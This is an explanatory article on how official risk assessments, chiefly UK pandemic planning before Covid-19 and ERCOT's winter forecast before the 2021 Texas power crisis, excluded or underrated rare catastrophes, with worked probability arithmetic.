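# How official reviews before past disasters dismissed low-probability catastrophes

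## What an official risk review does with a rare catastrophe

An official review, as used here, is a written assessment of a danger that a government, regulator, legislature or international body makes before anything has gone wrong. Some of these reviews cover tail risks, which are outcomes that the reviewers judge unlikely but that would do far more harm than the usual ones. Official reviews had looked at the danger, or a closely related one, before several of the best-known disasters of the past half-century, including the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the financial crisis of 2008, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case, the review had left the danger out, scored it low or called it remote.

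Official reviews come in several kinds. A risk register is a government's list of dangers, each scored for likelihood and impact. Regulators of hazardous industries commission probability studies, in which engineers trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident such as a reactor meltdown and multiply the probability of each failure in the chain. When a new hazard appears and data are scarce, ministers often appoint an expert working party, as the British government did in 1988 over a new brain disease in cattle. In economic surveillance reports, bodies such as the International Monetary Fund regularly judge whether a country's economy is sound. Parliamentary committees question witnesses in public and sometimes examine the work of other reviewers. Registers and probability studies put numbers on a danger, while a working party may offer only a sentence, but in every kind of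 review somebody has to decide which outcomes to consider, how likely and how bad they are, and what to tell the people in charge.

The United Kingdom publishes its method for handling rare catastrophes, so its National Risk Register is a convenient example. The register first appeared in 2008 as the public version of a classified document, the National Risk Assessment. In 2019, officials merged that document with a second classified assessment to form the present National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers 87 stand-alone risks and eight linked scenarios.

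### From scenario to minister

Each government department starts by scanning its own field for dangers, and many candidates never reach the list. A methodology paper from the classified 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, sets out the filters. In general officials wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. This is an exclusion threshold, a probability below which a review drops a scenario from consideration. For a deliberate attack, credible evidence of intent, capability and a weakness to exploit would do instead. The harm also had to be considerable, and the scenario had to add something, since officials tried not to list two dangers with much the same consequences. Candidates that failed went onto a list of "risks under review" for later reconsideration, and so did any danger for which there was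 too little evidence to make an assessment. Thin evidence is the normal condition of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. (The drafters also slipped in converting their threshold to a percentage. They wrote 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.)

Once a danger is on the list, the department must decide which version of it to score, because a flood or a cyber attack can be trivial or catastrophic. British officials use the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is meant to be "challenging yet plausible". In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. But in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee called it a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

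Officials use a reasonable worst-case scenario for every risk so that departments don't each choose their own level of severity. Otherwise the assessment would end up comparing the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. Officials also insist that the scenario is a planning tool, not a forecast, though readers forget this. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu, recorded her unease on that point, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. The drawback of the scenario is that planners exclude the highly unlikely extremes, which are the tail of the distribution, before anyone has estimated anything.

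The department then estimates the chance that this particular scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The answer becomes a score:

- 5 for a chance above 25%
- 4 for 5% to 25%
- 3 for 1% to 5%
- 2 for 0.2% to 1%
- 1 for anything below 0.2%

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each likelihood band represents a chance roughly five times that of the band below. The 2019 assessment used tenfold steps and a two-year period. The lowest band now covers risks with up to a 0.2% chance of happening in five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. If the 2019 threshold for excluding risks, about 1 in 100,000 a year, still applied, risks in that band could differ in likelihood by a factor of forty.

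Officials also score the scenario's impact. They rate it from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic cost, public outrage and damage to international relations, and combine the ratings into one number. This scale is also logarithmic. Because it stops at 5, a catastrophe ten times worse than one that already scores 5 gets the same score. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the figures, and scores can change because of new analysis alone. In 2026, officials raised the score for the loss of drinking water to 5 after concluding that they had underestimated its effects on essential services.

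The two scores place the danger on a matrix, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In the 2019 method, this position guided planning. Officials expected red risks to need plans of their own, while limited or moderate risks could share generic plans for common consequences such as mass casualties or power cuts. For severe but less likely risks, the choice between a specific and a generic plan was a matter of judgement, so a rare catastrophe was not guaranteed a plan of its own. The 2019 assessment also gave no score to several risks striking at once. The linked scenarios in the 2026 edition partly address this, but a Lords committee still found in November 2026 that plans too often dealt with individual emergencies rather than cascading crises, as summarised in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

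Somebody must then put the result into words. British intelligence analysts use a probability yardstick, a fixed set of phrases that each stand for a range of percentages, so that readers do not choose their own. The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column shows how the government's *National Risk Register* (2023) matched the phrases to its five likelihood scores.

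| Phrase | Range on the yardstick | Register's likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | 4 |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 5 |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 5 |

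The columns match only loosely, and the register stretches "highly unlikely" to cover 5% to 25% so that they line up. The bigger problem for rare catastrophes is in the top row, where three of the five scores share the phrase "remote chance". That phrase covers both a 4% chance and a 0.04% chance, which differ a hundredfold. Analysts also attach a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which shows how solid the evidence behind the probability is. A remote chance at low confidence is much less reassuring than one at high confidence, but readers can't see the difference if a summary drops the rating.

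In the last step of the procedure that the House of Lords committee described, the government's chief scientific adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers reviewed the completed assessments and signed them off. The version an individual minister sees can be very short. A note for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% in any year and deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% was the chance of any pandemic, including mild ones, based on the three in the twentieth century, so it was not the chance of the worst case.

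Once the assessment is signed off, a lead department is responsible for each risk. In 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, had no power to formally audit the departments' plans. The prime minister has since set up a Cabinet committee on resilience, chaired by Pat McFadden, who introduced the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

### Why a low likelihood settles very little

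A yearly probability sounds smaller than it is. If a danger has the same chance p of occurring each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 3% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.999^30). A risk register lists many dangers, and 20 unrelated ones with those same yearly odds have about a 45% chance of producing at least one disaster in that time.

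Likelihood also says nothing about size. Take two invented dangers, one common and small, the other rare and very large:

| | Small event | Large event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 4 | 100 |
| Chance within five years | 67% | 0.5% |
| Register's likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of 30 years without it | 0.1% | 97% |

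Expected deaths are an event's probability multiplied by its toll, and by that measure the large event is 25 times worse than the small one. It would have to be rarer than 1 in 25,000 a year for the small one to be worse. Yet an official could deal with the small event every few years for a whole career and almost certainly never see the large one. A fixed exclusion threshold makes the distortion worse. A rule that drops everything below 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude an event with a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of killing ten million people, even though its 50 expected deaths a year are more than twelve times those of the small event.

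The House of Lords committee concluded that the British assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". An early fact sheet on the UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* comes close to stating this as policy, describing how it gave the greatest weight to risks that were both more likely and more harmful. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, advised that likelihood should not be the main driver of priorities, because officials can seldom estimate it confidently across all risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed. In the United States, some agencies ignore risks below an arbitrary probability threshold, and the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, according to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022).

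Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that no government can sensibly prepare for every conceivable event, and that the British system relied on general capabilities it could adapt quickly. The country may therefore still have some defence against a danger missing from the register. Expected deaths also do not settle what a government should spend, since a large danger that is expensive to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with an easy remedy. Estimates for rare events are also the least reliable. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to keep calculating costs and benefits for catastrophes, but warns against relying on the numbers alone when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. These are good reasons for caution about any particular estimate, but they do not justify ranking dangers by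 likelihood, because likelihood is the less reliable half of the same estimate.

### Four forms of dismissal

Here, a review dismisses a rare catastrophe if it leaves the risk out, scores it low, calls it remote, or puts off acting on it. Each of these happens at a different point in the procedure.

Officials can leave a catastrophe out of a review when they choose which scenarios to assess. The whole danger may fall below a threshold, or it may stay on the list while the department settles on a reasonable worst case that excludes its extreme version. Such an omission is the hardest kind of dismissal to notice afterwards, because the document contains no entry for a critic to dispute.

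Officials estimate a risk's likelihood and impact, and a low score on the matrix gives it lower priority in planning. The score may be a fair reading of the evidence, but it may also come from a scenario that was too mild, as when the government's 2017 register projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

Reviewers call a danger "remote" when they write up their assessment, and that label can mislead even when their calculations are sound. A carefully calculated 4% and a guess can both be reported as "remote". In reviews that never used numbers, the word may be the only estimate of the danger's likelihood.

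Delay occurs when a review is handed to ministers, or afterwards. The reviewers have admitted the danger, sometimes plainly, but those with the power to act ask for another study or provide no money. The Lords committee thought governments had a standing disincentive to invest in protection against possible risks, especially low-probability ones.

None of the four is an error in itself. A register that dismissed nothing would be useless, and most unlikely events do not happen. A dismissal was a mistake only if the evidence or reasoning of the time did not support it. Showing this takes both a document from before the event, which preserves the reviewers' scenarios, numbers and wording, and the report of a later inquiry that used witnesses and internal papers to establish what the reviewers knew. The cases that follow have both. For British pandemic planning, they are the risk assessments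 of 2014 to 2019 and the Covid inquiry's report. All the cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often a dismissal turns out to be right. Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Where an inquiry condemns a review that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, the earlier document carries more weight.

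## One scenario standing for a whole class: UK pandemic planning before 2020

Many kinds of germ could cause a pandemic, but before 2020 British officials prepared for only one of them. In the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, the Department of Health described just two outbreaks of human disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new or newly recognised infection other than influenza, and officials pictured it as a small outbreak centred on hospitals. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, collected the assumptions behind both:

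| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners calculated influenza deaths by assuming that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick would die, which gives 750,000 deaths among 30 million patients and 820,000 among 32.8 million. In 2019 the two scenarios differed by a factor of about 4,000 in deaths, with no scenario in between, and officials assumed that the influenza scenario would represent every other pandemic well enough.

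### How the department arrived at 200 deaths

Officials based the smaller scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health services contained it. The department's 2014 entry, now the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibit *Emerging infectious diseases*, records the reasoning.

The worst-case scenario, based on SARS, was an outbreak that began abroad and reached Britain with returning travellers, who would infect their families and close contacts and then the staff of the hospitals that treated them. It assumed 2,000 casualties and a fatality rate of up to 10%, also taken from SARS, which gave a maximum of 200 deaths. It also included some short-term disruption to local intensive care and several weeks of postponed operations.

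The drafters then estimated the likelihood. New infections pass from animals to people fairly often, and they put the chance of this within five years at more than 1 in 20. But few of those infections go on to spread between people as SARS did. They cited H5N1 bird flu, which had infected people for four years without passing easily from one to another. SARS had not returned since 2003, apart from some laboratory infections. "On balance" they settled on a chance between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 over five years, which scored 3 out of 5. The impact also scored 3.

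Each step is defensible as part of an estimate of how likely another SARS is and how many people it would kill, but the entry's title covered much more than that. The drafters rated the likelihood low because easily transmitted infections are rare. When they estimated the impact, they did not consider how many people would die if one of those rare infections arrived and spread beyond hospitals.

By 2016 the drafters had most of the material for a larger scenario in front of them. In the background section of that year's entry, another exhibit of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they described HIV as a widespread and devastating new infection and noted that 36.9 million people were living with it. On the first page they judged an emerging disease unlikely to threaten Britain through sustained spread. Five pages later they wrote that a respiratory germ "could spread widely", given how easily influenza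 does. As a more extreme but less likely alternative to their main scenario they offered the Black Death, which killed around 60% of Europe's population. The entry therefore ran from a reasonable worst case of 1,000 deaths at most straight to the worst plague in European history, and a pandemic the size of Covid-19 falls in the gap. The drafters marked their confidence as low and conceded that the assessment was "simply based on the historical record of emerged diseases". (They also scored the likelihood as 4 at the top of the entry and 3 in the text.)

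The 2019 entry came closer still. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy, the scenario is an outbreak in Britain of a new respiratory coronavirus. Officials modelled it on SARS and on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related disease that had caused 186 cases and 36 deaths in South Korea in 2015. They gave it a likelihood of 0.5% to 5% and, again, 200 deaths. But on a further page they warned that casualties and deaths could be "much higher", depending on how easily the disease spread and how fast doctors recognised it. Nobody in the department or the Foreign Office had modelled the effect on British nationals overseas. On an assessment form released by the inquiry, officials assumed that deaths would stay more or less within one region but added that "this cannot be guaranteed". Hallett found that the 2019 scenario was also based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control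 the outbreak.

A few months before Covid-19 appeared, the British government had on file a scenario for an airborne coronavirus arriving from abroad, with written warnings that the estimated death toll might be far too low. But it had no version of the scenario in which containment failed.

### What was lost on the way up

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Health and other bodies, provided the scientific authority for these figures. The Cabinet Office had asked it to identify infectious disease risks and judge their likelihood and impact. According to the committee's annual report for 2013 (Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, 2024), a working group of five members, with extra experts and officials from the department, drafted three scenarios, and in February 2013 the full committee considered how likely and how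 harmful each would be over the next five years.

In February 2013, committee members called a SARS-like event "likely" and "probable" but added, in words that Hallett quotes, that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The next year's assessment nevertheless estimated both. The drafters wrote that the committee had endorsed the figures, and in 2016 they attributed the "impact and likelihood estimations" to its expert opinion. The committee may have approved the figures later, but Hallett traces the 2014 and 2016 scenarios to the 2013 advice.

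The advisers' word "likely" also doesn't match the department's score of 3. On today's probability yardstick "likely" starts at about 55%, while a score of 3 meant 5% at most. The members of the scientific committee may not have been using the yardstick in 2013, and they may have meant only that some new infection would emerge. Still, a gap of at least tenfold between their language and the department's number was reason enough to ask them what they meant.

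Even less of this uncertainty reached readers of the risk matrix. They saw a marker in the middle of the likelihood scale, while the drafters' doubts were in notes many pages away. From 2008 to 2019, successive assessments also reassured readers that there was a national contingency plan for SARS, which was supposed to be the basis for handling any similar outbreak. Hallett asked the government for this plan but never received it, and she is not satisfied that it existed. The closest documents she received were a 2003 interim plan by the Health Protection Agency and a 2014 internal document on MERS by its successor, Public Health England. The foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) described the country's approach to resilience as "world-leading".

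### What a threshold does to a scenario without a number

In 2014 and 2016 the exclusion threshold was a 1 in 20,000 chance over the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. The 2019 threshold of 1 in 100,000 over one to two years was much the same.

A likelihood threshold works only when someone has estimated the likelihood. Without an estimate, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The 2019 method required evidence that a scenario was likely enough to include, so it excluded scenarios nobody had studied along with those that had been studied and found negligible.

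A pandemic coronavirus would probably have passed the likelihood test if anyone had applied it. At the low end of the department's 2014 range, a SARS-like outbreak had a 1 in 200 chance of reaching Britain within five years. If one such outbreak in a hundred escaped control and became a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic was 1 in 20,000, exactly the threshold. At the high end, one in a thousand would have been enough. To exclude the scenario on likelihood, an official would have needed to be at least 99% confident that an outbreak would be contained, or 99.9% at the high end. Such confidence is hard to reconcile with the 2016 remark that a respiratory infection could spread widely.

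The rule against near-duplicates was the bigger obstacle. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the 2019 method, a cross-government group asked whether each new scenario proposed by a department had unique consequences, and whether it was much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. A coronavirus pandemic looks like an influenza pandemic on most of the scales that officials used, with mass illness, overloaded hospitals and absent staff, and they would have thought it less likely. The rule is a sensible way to keep a list short if the plans for one danger also work for the other, but nobody had checked whether the influenza plans would work for a coronavirus.

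### Five flaws and the officials' defence

Hallett identified five flaws in the UK's approach to assessing risk:

1. Officials relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood, which shut out other types of pandemic.
2. They planned to deal with the impact of the disease rather than to stop it spreading.
3. They took too little account of how one emergency sets off others, including the harm that the response itself can do.
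4. They neglected long-term weaknesses such as poverty and poor health, and the people whom these leave vulnerable.
5. They did not connect the assessment closely enough to a plan, so they did not work out what they would need for testing, tracing and isolation.

Relying on influenza did more harm because the government had not planned for prevention. Its 2011 influenza strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. In the influenza scenario, drafters deliberately ignored countermeasures because they could not predict how well these would work against an unknown virus. In the emerging disease scenario, they assumed that countermeasures would succeed. Officials had adopted reasonable worst-case scenarios so that they could compare risks on the same basis, but here they compared an uncontrolled outbreak with a controlled one. That choice accounts for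 much of the 4,000-fold difference in deaths between the two scenarios.

Planners also prepared for small outbreaks and mass illness separately. They planned contact tracing only for small outbreaks, but Covid-19 required it on the scale of a large one. Hallett found that too little had been done to connect the groups working on dangerous imported infections with those working on influenza. Emma Reed, an official whose responsibilities included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

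Several of these criticisms predate the pandemic, so hindsight bias cannot account for all of them. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment unevenly in decisions about prevention. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". His successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, raised the definition of worst-case scenarios and the links between risks in July 2019, five months before the first cluster of Covid-19 cases came to light in Wuhan. Hammond (2019) agreed in her reply of 24 July, *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, that both should be the priority.

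The neglect of knock-on effects lasted longer. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness noted that the assessments still lacked a full study of the risks of lockdowns and similar measures. Lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Some witnesses and departments argued that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because the SARS and MERS outbreaks were recent. In the department's 2019 entry, officials had foreseen a coronavirus from abroad but got its scale wrong, which is stronger evidence against the claim than a judgment made afterwards.

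Katharine Hammond's main defence to the inquiry was that her unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several scenarios for each pandemic risk. This is a serious point for the register as a whole, because several scenarios for every risk would have multiplied each department's work. It is weaker for infectious disease, because a scenario in which the coronavirus spread beyond hospitals would have added only a few pages to what the Department of Health had already written. In 2019 it had three variations on its emerging disease scenario, including one on drug-resistant gonorrhoea, with 81 cases in England over two and a half years.

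The defence of planning for influenza is stronger. Experts across the Western world considered pandemic influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, while the coronavirus outbreaks known by 2019 had all stayed far smaller. An official in 2014 with money for only one detailed pandemic scenario was right to choose influenza. Hallett calls it rational to have included both influenza and a smaller outbreak like SARS, but objects that officials left out everything else.

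How well influenza stood in for a coronavirus is partly a matter of record. On 10 February 2020, staff of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, drew up *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020), which set the 2019 influenza scenario beside early estimates for the new virus:

| | Influenza scenario | New coronavirus, early estimate |
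|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that die | 2.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Incubation period | 1 to 3 days | 2 to 14 days, average 5 |
| People infected by each case | no figure | 2 to 3 in Wuhan |
| Time for cases to double | no figure | 3 to 5 days |

The influenza scenario was a good guide to deaths, and planners could have used it almost unchanged to work out how many mortuary places to find. But the longer incubation period matters a great deal for control, because it gives contact tracers more time to reach people before they infect others. The scenario also had no figure for the speed of spread, which planners would need to judge whether tracing or isolation could work. Influenza may have been the right pandemic to rank first, but the scenario did not show planners what kind of response another pandemic would need.

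An extra scenario might not have changed much in 2020. Hallett concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any kind of catastrophic emergency, even though influenza had been at the top of the government's list of risks for years. A scenario gives a reason to build testing and tracing capacity, but that capacity still needs funding.

### What changed after Covid-19

No outside body had reviewed the government's risk assessment method until the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so in January 2021. The academy delivered its *External Review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) Methodology* (2021) that September. The academy advised officials to give likelihood less weight and to write a range of scenarios for each risk, so that they could explore uncertainty and find out what extra planning each scenario required. It also called for a cross-government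 study of how risks connect.

Officials adopted part of this. In the 2022 assessment, extracts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released, they replaced the influenza entry with a generic pandemic that did not depend on one disease. They raised the likelihood of both the pandemic and the emerging disease scenarios, and the impact of the emerging disease scenario. By February 2024 colleagues were presenting updated versions of both to SPI-M, the government's pandemic modelling group, according to its *Minutes 8 February 2024* (2024). In the public register that preceded the 2026 edition, the Cabinet Office said it still based its pandemic scenario on a respiratory disease because experts thought that was the most probable cause, but that planning covered five routes of infection, including blood, touch, food and insects.

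In July 2024, Hallett welcomed the generic scenarios but thought the government had not explained how it would carry out the rest of the academy's advice. She recommended replacing single reasonable worst-case scenarios with a wider range that also took prevention into account. In January 2025, the UK government responded that it had "reviewed and strengthened national risk assessment, bringing in greater external challenge" and had designed a national programme of exercises. The 2026 register still used the reasonable worst case.

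In that register, the pandemic is caused by "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen not yet known. The UK government gives it the highest impact score and a 5% to 25% chance over five years. The old estimate of 3% a year for an influenza pandemic is equivalent to about 14% over five years, in the middle of that range, so officials did not need to name the pathogen to estimate its likelihood. Half the population still falls ill, as in the 2014 influenza scenario. The register still has a separate entry for smaller outbreaks of emerging disease, such as Ebola and hantavirus, but the large scenario is no longer limited to influenza.

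A month before the 2026 register, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), created in 2021 to prepare for health emergencies, published a more detailed assessment. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers 22 risks over the next five years, including Ebola, Lassa fever and Nipah virus. It lists pandemic influenza and a coronavirus pandemic separately, and the coronavirus pandemic is the scenario that was missing in 2019. Like the register's impact scale, its fatality scale has a ceiling, and any risk with more than 5,000 deaths gets the top score.

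The agency did not score disease X because it considered its method inappropriate for a wholly hypothetical threat. It expects that such a disease would resemble one of the scenarios it describes, but concedes that this "cannot be guaranteed". Officials once made the same assumption about influenza, and it is safer now only to the extent that the agency has more scenarios that an unknown disease could resemble.

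## Taking the worst recent event as the worst possible: the Texas power grid before February 2021

The people who ran the Texas power grid based their scenario for an extreme winter on a cold spell in 2011. In February 2021, a worse cold spell cut off power to more than 4.5 million people.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the grid that supplies about 90% of the state. The state legislature and the Public Utility Commission oversee ERCOT, and the commission's rules require it to assess whether it will have enough power in extreme weather. ERCOT did this in an assessment published before each season. On its web page *Resource Adequacy 2020* (2020), it described the assessment as an early indicator of the risk that it would have to declare an emergency.

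### Four sums in November 2020

In its final assessment for the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT (2020) expected to have 82,513 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity. From this total the analysts subtracted demand at the coldest hour of the winter, and then the capacity of plants that would be out of service for maintenance or because of a breakdown. They did the sum for four cases:

| MW | Expected demand | Expected demand, low wind | Extreme demand, typical outages | Extreme demand, extreme outages |
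|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 | 82,513 |
| Peak demand | 57,699 | 57,699 | 67,208 | 67,208 |
| Plants out of service | 8,616 | 8,616 | 9,413 | 13,953 |
| Wind shortfall | 0 | 5,279 | 0 | 0 |
| Left in reserve | 16,198 | 10,919 | 5,892 | 1,352 |

ERCOT treated a reserve below 2,300 MW as a sign that it might have to declare an emergency, so the 1,352 MW left in the last column was dangerous by its own standard. Pete Warnken, ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy, nevertheless announced that there was "sufficient generation to adequately serve our customers". Supply did exceed demand in all four columns, but none of them combined low wind, extreme demand and extreme outages. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry into the storm by FERC and NERC, combined all three and calculated a shortage of 3,927 MW. ERCOT also warned that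 it did not intend the scenarios to indicate how likely any outcome was, so readers could not tell whether the last column described one winter in five or one in five hundred.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, published a more reassuring figure than ERCOT did. Its *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) gave Texas a reserve margin of 49.8%, against a target of 13.75%. A reserve margin is the capacity left over at the expected peak, as a percentage of that peak. It is based on an ordinary winter's demand and makes no deduction for broken plants, so it is a poor guide to tail risk. NERC warned that emergency measures might be needed if extreme demand coincided with extreme outages, but the first highlight on the same page was that ERCOT anticipated "no reliability issues". A market analyst quoted in S&P Global's *ERCOT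 expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020) saw little prospect of higher prices "given the very substantial reserve margins".

### The storm

An Arctic front reached Texas in the second week of February 2021. By the morning of 15 February it was 4°F (−16°C) in Dallas, where the normal low for the date is 39°F (4°C). The evening before, demand had reached a winter record of 69,871 MW, above ERCOT's extreme case, and overnight power plants began to fail in large numbers.

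At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT's operators ordered the first power cuts, and for the next half hour they were close to losing the whole grid. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops, and if it stays too low for nine minutes, many power plants disconnect automatically. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, another 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the entire Texas grid. The operators stopped the fall by cutting off customers. The cuts reached 10,500 MW by 2 a.m. and 20,000 MW by the evening, and they continued for nearly three days. None of the four cases in the assessment was nearly this severe.

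FERC and NERC (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) compared forecast and actual demand and tallied the failed plants:

| MW | Expected case | Extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 without the power cuts (estimate) |
| Plants out of service | 8,616 | 13,953 | 34,000 on average for two days; 47,744 at worst |

The larger of the two outage figures for the storm is the full rated capacity of everything out of service, including wind farms that nobody expected to run at full power in winter. The smaller counts only what planners had expected those plants to supply, which is closer to ERCOT's method. Compared with the smaller figure, the extreme case underestimated outages by about 20,000 MW. It also underestimated demand by 9,600 MW, so roughly two-thirds of the error came from the outage estimate.

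At least 210 people died, mostly because of the power cuts. They died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The Dallas Express puts the toll at 246. Some households had no power for four days, and more than 14 million people had to boil their water. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the damage to the state's economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

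The cold caused a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. It raised demand while disabling power plants and cutting their fuel supply. Gas production in Texas fell 70% below its January average as wells froze. Power cuts then shut down some gas facilities, because most of the facilities investigators surveyed were not on the list of critical customers that utilities must protect. The loss of gas reduced electricity generation, which led to more power cuts. ERCOT's allowance for fuel supply problems covered only some plants in north Texas and was based on the peak hours of a single cold day in January 2018.

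Average wind output, by contrast, was within the range ERCOT had considered. It was 3,100 MW on the three worst days, less than half the 7,070 MW in the forecast but more than the 1,791 MW in the low-wind case. At one point, output fell to about 500 MW.

The Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring operator, also forecast too little demand. It had produced its severe forecast by adding 5% to its ordinary one. But it and another neighbour, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, could together import nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions to the east, and they had to cut only 3,418 MW. The Texas grid has few links to the rest of the country and can import only about 1,200 MW, so ERCOT's forecasting error had far worse consequences.

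### Where the "extreme" winter came from

ERCOT's analysts based expected demand on average weather at the winter peaks of 2004 to 2018. They based extreme demand on the winter of 2011, adjusted for economic growth. That estimate was only 1,300 MW above the record set in January 2018, during a cold spell less severe than the one in 2011.

The "extreme" forecast of 67,208 MW was also less extreme than its label suggests. FERC and NERC class it as a 90/10 forecast, meaning that demand had a 10% chance of exceeding it in a given winter. If that was right, the chance of exceeding it at least once in ten winters was 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

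The outage allowance came from even less evidence. ERCOT used the 95th percentile of outages on weekday mornings in the three winters from 2017–18 to 2019–20, the level that outages stayed below on 95% of those mornings. A winter has about 64 weekdays, so one would expect outages to exceed that level on about three mornings every year. The allowance therefore reflected a bad day in an ordinary winter and gave no estimate of outages on the coldest day in a decade.

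By using those three winters, the analysts also left out the outages of the 2011 storm, even though they took their extreme demand from it. Breakdowns during that storm reached 14,702 MW. ERCOT's extreme case for 2020–21 allowed 9,879 MW for breakdowns and the rest of its outage total for planned maintenance. The two breakdown figures may not be exactly comparable, but ERCOT could have calculated in 2020 that combining the demand and breakdowns of 2011 would use up the 1,352 MW reserve.

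Older freezes were also on record. The winter of 1989 is still the coldest recorded in the Houston and Galveston areas, with 14 days below freezing and lower temperatures than in 2021. Operators had to cut off customers that winter too. In 1983, seven cold fronts arrived.

ERCOT had a fair reason not to use demand figures from the 1980s, because the state's population, power plants and heating had all changed. But weather records from that decade were still useful, because planners can calculate how much power today's customers would need, and how today's plants would perform, in the temperatures of December 1989. ERCOT already published hourly wind profiles going back to 1980, including some for wind farms not yet built.

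Planners who rely on a short run of mild winters underestimate peak demand more in the South than elsewhere. Many homes there have electric resistance heaters that come on only when it is very cold, and demand then climbs steeply. FERC and NERC concluded that forecasts based mostly on mild winters could not predict demand on such days. They suggested using only severe winters to forecast the extreme case.

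### What a short record can rule out

If an event has the same independent chance p each year, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n. A statistician who wants to know how large p could be, given a quiet record, looks for the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true yearly risk were any higher, a record that long with no events would occur less than one time in twenty.

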